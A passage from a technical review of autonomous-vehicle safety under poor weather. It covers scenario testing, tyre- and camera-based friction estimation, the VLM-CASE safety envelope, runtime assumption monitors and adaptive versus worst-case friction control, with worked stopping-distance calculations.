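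In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC tested the emergency braking of six cars in poor visibility. Avto magazin's *Megla in dež razkrivata nevarno slabost sodobnih avtomobilov* (2026) reports that fog and rain exposed a dangerous weakness. Wietlisbach's *Neue Notbremsassistenten übersehen Kinder in Warnkleidung* (2026) reports that some of the systems had trouble detecting pedestrians, especially children. The test shows that bad weather is still a problem for new cars, though it concerned emergency braking rather than lane keeping.

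Standard tests of lane keeping still favour good conditions. IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), an American rating protocol, requires flat, straight roads with clear lane lines and excludes rain, snow and fog. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026), a European protocol, defines road surface grip by a measurement made without water. Such rules make results repeatable and comparisons between cars fair. But in the invented example, such a test would measure only the values in the dry column.

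### Testing conditions together

Testers can avoid the mistake of multiplying averages by sampling whole situations, with the speed, light, rain and road surface that occurred together. If they sample each condition separately, combinations appear at the wrong frequencies, with too many cars at full speed in a downpour, for example.

Testers can also test dangerous combinations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. In the invented example, 10,000 randomly chosen situations would contain about 50 lane departures on wet roads. If half the situations were wet, there would be about 250, which makes the estimate of the wet failure rate more precise. Multiplying that rate, 5%, by the true share of wet roads, 10%, still gives the correct contribution of wet roads to the overall failure rate. Testers need to know how often roads are wet, but they can easily redo the calculation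 for a rainier region.

To work out the risk for a different climate, a reader needs results for each combination of conditions. Vassilev and colleagues describe eight simulated cases in detail and say that a large share of the 2,028 scenarios went well, but they do not report how many failed or in which weather.

An error's score should also depend on its consequences at the speed driven. Suppose a car at 30 mph recognises a stop sign from 25 metres. By the NIST formula, it crosses the stop line at about 13 km/h on dry asphalt and 40 km/h on wet asphalt. A perception benchmark would give both runs the same score. For lane keeping, testers can check each misreading against the invariant at the car's actual speed. Grip is harder to account for because logs rarely record it, but testers can repeat the calculation for several friction coefficients and report all the results.

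The number of combinations limits how thoroughly these conditions can be tested. The first NIST set had 972 scenarios, which combined five weather settings at three levels each with four kinds of obstruction. Adding three speeds and three levels of grip would make 8,748. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure for each combination, or about 2.6 million runs in total. Vassilev and colleagues call this growth a fundamental limitation of their design, and suggest random sampling or a search that concentrates on conditions where the detectors do badly. Such a search finds failures faster but does not show how often they occur.

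Another option is to cover only pairs of conditions. For the original 972 combinations, 18 well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of settings at least once. They could still miss a failure that requires three conditions, such as rain, darkness and a parked ambulance. One run per pair also does not give a failure rate.

As conditions are combined, data becomes scarce much sooner in road tests than in simulations. If rain was as common above 90 km/h as at other speeds in Chaudhary's study, only about five of the 2,154 sections had both rain and speeds above 90 km/h. Popov and colleagues expect that their method could handle tens of thousands of conditions computationally, but their recordings had too little data even for eight conditions. Of the 56 possible transitions between those eight, seven never occurred and four occurred between one and four times.

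## Can a car detect hidden conditions in time to act on them?

Tests cover only some combinations of speed, light and grip, so it would help if a car could detect which combination it is in. It can measure its speed well, but grip is harder. Grip can be measured from the tyres only when they are close to sliding. A camera can predict it earlier, but less reliably.

### Speed

A car can measure its speed in several ways, which fail differently. During hard braking, a wheel may turn 15% slower than the car's motion requires, so at 30 metres per second, the speed calculated from its encoder alone would be 25.5 metres per second. Satellite positioning does not depend on the tyres but drops out in tunnels. An inertial unit measures acceleration, which the car can add up over time to bridge a gap of a few seconds before small errors accumulate. A Kalman filter combines the three, giving more weight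 to those with smaller expected errors. The remaining error is usually small enough to cover with a margin, since a 1% error in speed changes the braking distance by only 2%.

### What a slipping tyre reveals

A tyre always slips a little when it exerts force on the road. When the car brakes, its wheels turn slightly too slowly for its speed, and in a bend its tyres point slightly away from their direction of travel. The force grows with the slip until it reaches a peak, and the car can determine the friction coefficient only from this peak.

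FrictionMap, the method Ojala proposes, therefore uses only moments of high slip. First, a Kalman filter estimates the car's motion and the forces on its tyres from position, acceleration, turning rate, wheel speeds, engine torque and steering angle. The program then calculates the slip along the wheel, κ, and the slip angle across it, α:

κ = (R·ω − v_x) / |v_x|

tan α = −v_y / v_x

R is the radius of the wheel, ω its rotation speed, and v_x and v_y its forward and sideways speeds. The program keeps only the moments at which √(κ² + tan²α) exceeds 0.15, which means that the wheel turns 15% too fast or too slowly, or points about 8.5° away from its direction of travel. For these moments it divides the tyre force by the load:

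μ = √(F_x² + F_y²) / F_z

The load F_z includes the weight that shifts forwards when the car brakes. Finally, the program takes the five highest values from each 20-metre stretch of road and fits a smooth curve through them, with a range of uncertainty.

In Ojala's simulated car, the front axle carries 8,186 newtons. If its tyres slide while transmitting 3,270 newtons to the road, the friction coefficient is 0.4. Gentle braking that transmits 800 newtons without sliding shows only that the coefficient is at least 0.1.

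Ojala tested the method on a simulated saloon that braked, accelerated and steered hard across patches of different friction. The method's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 for four ordinary filters that estimate friction during the drive. When the same filters ignored moments with too little slip to be informative, their errors fell to between 0.10 and 0.14. Much of the method's advantage therefore comes from disregarding calm driving. Ojala expects worse results from natural driving, in which tyres rarely reach their limit.

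FrictionMap runs after the drive, so it cannot warn the car that collected the data. Connected cars could share the resulting map with cars behind them, but the map goes out of date when it starts to rain or a wet road freezes.

Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues (2025), in *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing*, detect slipping during the drive by comparing the speed and turning rate a car was told to achieve with those it achieves. A large difference means that the car is slipping. They estimate the friction coefficient by dividing the largest acceleration measured while the car was not slipping by the acceleration of gravity. They tested the method with a one-tenth-scale car on tile, cardboard and acrylic. It detected all 148 slips, with two false alarms, and its average errors in the friction coefficient were 0.04 to 0.14, depending on the surface.

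A careful driver would never approach the limit of grip, so this method would underestimate it, which is the safe direction for an error. In the tests, however, the average estimates were slightly too high on all three surfaces, perhaps because sensor noise tends to raise a measured maximum.

The detected start of a slip differed from the visible start by 0.41 to 0.58 seconds on average. Part of that difference may be labelling error, since people marked the visible start from video. A full-sized car at 30 metres per second would travel 12 to 17 metres in that time. In the earlier calculation, a car at this speed with a heading error of 5° had only 0.15 seconds to spare, even with good grip.

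### Predicting grip before the car arrives

*Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing via Attention-Based Priors* (2026) makes the same objection to filters based on a model of the car, because they identify a change in friction only after the car's motion has deviated. A camera can see the surface ahead. Weather services can warn of rain or frost over a wider area, but their warnings can come too late, as in the Atlanta flood.

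Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2025), in *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation*, trained networks to predict grip from camera images, using 37 hours of driving in Finland. The reference values came from an optical road-surface sensor, and the team matched each value to the corresponding pixels in earlier images. The sensor itself only estimates grip, with an expected accuracy of about 0.1, so the networks' real errors could be larger than the measured ones.

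| Source | Test conditions | Error in the friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ojala, after the drive | Simulated saloon, hard driving | 0.05 |
| Ojala, best filters during the drive | Same | 0.10–0.14 |
| Oeltjen and colleagues | Small car on three indoor surfaces | 0.04–0.14 |
| Maanpää and colleagues, familiar conditions | Real roads in Finland | 0.06–0.09 |
| Maanpää and colleagues, three new drives | Snowy, wet and slushy roads in Finland | 0.09–0.14 |

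The camera figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large mistakes more weight than the plain averages in the other rows do.

### Why the best guess is not enough

An estimated friction coefficient is another perception output, and it can be wrong like any other. Suppose a car can see 50 metres of clear road and must be able to stop within that distance. If its reaction time is ignored, its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), so the highest permitted speed is

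v = √(2·μ·g·50 m)

The table shows what happens if the car overestimates the coefficient by 0.1.

| True μ | Estimated μ | Safe speed | Speed the estimate permits | Actual stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 94 km/h | 101 km/h | 57 m |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 62 km/h | 71 km/h | 67 m |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 36 km/h | 50 km/h | 100 m |

The same error adds 7 metres to the stopping distance on a good road and 50 metres on ice. In all three cases, the car is still travelling at 36 km/h at the end of the 50 metres, because the energy left after braking over that distance depends only on the size of the error.

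A best guess of the friction coefficient is too high about half the time, so a verifier has to use the lowest plausible value. If the best guess is 0.4 and the lower bound is 0.3, the permitted speed falls from 71 to 62 km/h.

The bound can also be wrong. In Ojala's simulation, each filter also gave a range that should have contained the true coefficient 68% of the time. For two of the ordinary filters, the range contained it only 8% and 9% of the time. Maanpää and colleagues tested lower bounds that 95% of the grip values should have exceeded. They compared four standard methods with their own, which first determines the type of surface. The table shows how often the bounds held.

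| Images | Four standard methods | Surface-type method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 89.5–96.7% | 97.3% |
| New drive, dark with snowfall | 80.1–97.0% | 88.8% |
| New drive, snowy road by day | 86.6–93.6% | 99.6% |
| New drive, wet and slushy | 67.5–82.7% | 97.7% |

The surface-type method estimates how likely the road is to be dry, wet, snowy, icy or slushy, then mixes the grip values recorded for each type in those proportions. This makes its bounds more reliable overall, but also lower. In familiar conditions the average bound was 0.58, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the standard methods.

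Like the conformal bounds, a 95% bound on grip can leave out a rare danger. If a network assigns a 96% probability to a stretch of road being wet and 4% to it being icy, the bound can be a grip value for wet road, even though a 4% chance of ice is too high to ignore at motorway speed.

Combining camera-based and tyre-based friction estimates can help, because the camera covers the road further ahead and the tyre-based estimates are more accurate. *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates for Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control* (2021) describes a way to combine them that avoids overestimating friction. In a simulated emergency manoeuvre, the car used at most 5.6% less tyre force with this method than when it was given the true friction. The test used emulated friction estimates with assumed limits on their errors.

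### VLM-CASE: from a picture to a safety limit

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) proposes setting a car's safety limits with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. Every two seconds, the model uses the camera image to label the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather, the time of day and the artificial lighting. A fixed table converts the surface label into a friction coefficient of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. The other labels produce a visibility score between 0 and 1.

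The two numbers define a safety envelope, which is the set of steering and braking commands the car may use. The envelope has three parts. Braking and steering together may not demand more than the available grip:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μ·g

Here a_x is the car's lengthwise acceleration and a_y its sideways acceleration. The car must keep enough distance to stop if the car in front brakes hard, plus an extra margin in poor visibility. It must also be able to stop any sideways drift before it reaches the edge of the lane. A separate controller chooses commands within the envelope 20 times per second, without waiting for the slower language model.

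The envelope protects the car only if the actual friction is at least as high as assumed, the car in front brakes no harder than assumed, and the measured position and speed are right. If the model classifies snow as dry road, the controller follows unsafe limits. The table also uses one typical friction coefficient for each surface instead of a lower bound, and it has no entry for ice. If the model labels black ice as wet, the controller uses a coefficient of 0.4 when the true value may be 0.1. With 50 metres of visible road, the car would drive at 71 km/h and still be moving at 62 km/h after braking for the full 50 metres.

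A correct label can also cause problems if it arrives late. At 20 metres per second, changing the label from dry to snow increases the braking distance in the gap rule from about 25 to 102 metres. If the car is following at the dry-road distance, no command can open the extra 76 metres at once, so the envelope temporarily contains no permitted command. Yang and colleagues do not prove that a permitted command always exists.

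After extra training on simulator images, the model labelled the road surface correctly in 99.4% of test images, up from 84.5%. If errors were independent, a car that labels the surface every two seconds would still get it wrong about once every six minutes. The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, with snow painted onto the road.

The driving tests compared VLM-CASE with an identical envelope fixed for a dry road in clear weather, and with two other controllers. In the hardest test, the car ahead braked to a stop in one of three conditions. VLM-CASE succeeded in all 54 runs, while the fixed envelope succeeded in 81.5% overall and half of those on snow. With no car ahead, the fixed envelope completed 6 of 18 runs on snow, while VLM-CASE slowed down before bends and completed all 18.

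In the braking test, a version that adapted only the friction coefficient succeeded in every snow run. On a wet road at night, it failed once in 18 runs, while a version that adapted only to visibility never failed. The visibility version kept a longer gap, which allowed gentler braking and left more grip for steering. This benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is a single failed run.

These results show the benefit of having the right friction coefficient more than the benefit of estimating it from an image. Yang and colleagues had calibrated the table to the simulator's own surfaces, and each run used the same surface throughout, so the car never had to detect a change. In practice, up to two seconds can pass before the next image, and the model takes another 1.2 seconds to process it. A car at 90 km/h travels 80 metres in those 3.2 seconds.

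### Watching whether a proof still applies

A program can check whether the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold, instead of estimating grip. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) calls for guards that trigger a fail-safe action when inputs leave the conditions a proof covers. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method that automates part of this. The method analyses the rest of the system to derive a condition on the neural network's outputs that keeps the whole system safe, and a monitor checks the outputs against that condition while the system runs.

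Many assumptions can't be checked directly. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) therefore have each monitor report a probability that its assumption holds. They first prove the system safe under a list of assumptions. Then they calibrate the monitors on recorded data, so that assumptions reported with 80% confidence hold about 80% of the time. Finally, they combine the confidences according to the logic of the proof.

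If the proof needs two assumptions and each monitor reports a 90% probability that its assumption holds, multiplying gives 81% for both. This is exact if the assumptions fail independently. If rain causes both to fail together, the true probability can be as high as 90%, so the product is cautious. But if the proof needs only one of two cameras to work, and each works with 90% probability, assuming independence can overstate the probability. It gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%, but the true figure is 90% if rain always blinds both cameras together.

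Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill and on an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. One monitor checked whether the vehicle's state was among those the proof covers, and the other checked whether its measurements were consistent with the assumed model. For the car, multiplying the two monitors' confidences gave a value that differed from the actual rate of safe outcomes by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.24 and 0.29 for the single monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the average difference was 0.107, only slightly better than the 0.111 of the best single monitor.

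They also prove an upper limit on the product's average error. With the car monitors' measured worst-case errors, that limit is above 0.5, which is loose for a confidence between 0 and 1. The measured error was 0.09.

A monitor that compares a car's motion with a model's predictions can have difficulty detecting low grip. A car driving straight ahead on ice moves almost exactly as a model of a dry road predicts, so the monitor would report high confidence until the first bend.

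### Restricting the operating domain while driving

When an assumption becomes doubtful, the car can restrict itself to conditions for which it still has evidence of safety. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that the car store a description of its operating domain and update it as the car's capabilities change. If a sensor fails, for example, the car might exclude fast roads but continue on slow ones. Colwell built a working version for a research vehicle.

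The car also has to recognise when it is leaving the domain. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities, to combine what the car observes with failure rates from earlier tests. Where a detailed map is available, the program also compares the lane markings and landmarks the car detects with their mapped positions. The map thus provides some ground truth that can expose a wrong lane estimate, but it does not contain the current friction coefficient.

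As with slippery bends, the car needs room to slow down before it reaches that stretch. If the lowest plausible friction coefficient falls from 0.7 to 0.3, slowing from 94 to 62 km/h at 0.25 g takes 80 metres, which is more than the 50 metres the car can see.

### Adapting or always assuming the worst

Always assuming the worst conditions avoids the delay and any false reassurance, but the car must drive more slowly. A car that can see 50 metres ahead and always allows for ice must stay at or below 36 km/h, even on a good dry road where 94 km/h would be safe.

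*Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated 2.4-kilometre track. After a short dry stretch, the friction coefficient dropped to 0.3 and then changed four more times.

| Assumed friction coefficient | Result |
|---|---|
| Always 1.0 | Crashed after 200 m |
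| Always 0.6 | Crashed after 262 m |
| Always 0.3 | Finished in 202.7 s |
| Estimated while driving, starting at 1.0 | Finished in 153.2 s |

The adaptive car was 24% faster than the cautious one and stayed about as close to its path, deviating by at most 0.77 metres compared with 0.78. The adaptive car's program learns friction from the relation between slip and tyre force. A monitor suspends learning when extra slip adds little force, because the tyre is then close to sliding and the program's tyre model no longer applies. While learning is suspended, the program moves its estimate towards the lowest value in its range of possible friction.

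The program makes this correction gradually. If the limits tightened suddenly, the car's current state might already violate them, leaving the planner with no solution. The same problem arises in VLM-CASE when a label changes. Because the correction is gradual, the program briefly plans with more grip than the evidence supports.

Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on the error in the car's speed that holds even if the friction estimate is wrong. The proof assumes that friction lies within known bounds, the tyres do not reach their limit, and the car can deliver the commanded force. It does not cover whether the car stays in its lane.

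The track made adaptation easier in two ways. First, a car driving for the fastest possible lap brakes and accelerates hard, so it can keep estimating the available grip from how its tyres respond. An ordinary commute would not provide this information as consistently. Second, the car that always assumed a dry road covered about 177 metres of the first slippery patch before it crashed, so the adaptive car had a similar distance to correct its estimate. A sharp bend immediately after the change would have been a harder test.

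The worst-case car also had an advantage, because its assumed friction coefficient of 0.3 was exactly the lowest on the track, while the adaptive program allowed for values down to 0.2. A fixed assumption of 0.2 would have lowered the worst-case car's permitted speed in bends by another 18%.

Combining the two approaches seems best. The car can start by assuming a low friction coefficient and raise it only on evidence about the road ahead. Some evidence is simple, such as an air temperature of 20°C, which usually rules out ice, though not deep water or spilled oil. If that raises the lowest plausible coefficient from 0.1 to 0.3, the permitted speed with 50 metres of visible road rises from 36 to 62 km/h.

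To go any faster, the car must rely on an estimate that the road is better than the worst case. If that estimate is wrong, it can cause a crash, whereas a wrong estimate that only makes the car more cautious slows it down. An estimate used to raise speed therefore needs a lower bound that holds on unfamiliar roads. In the Finnish tests, even the most reliable method fell short of its 95% target on one of three new drives.
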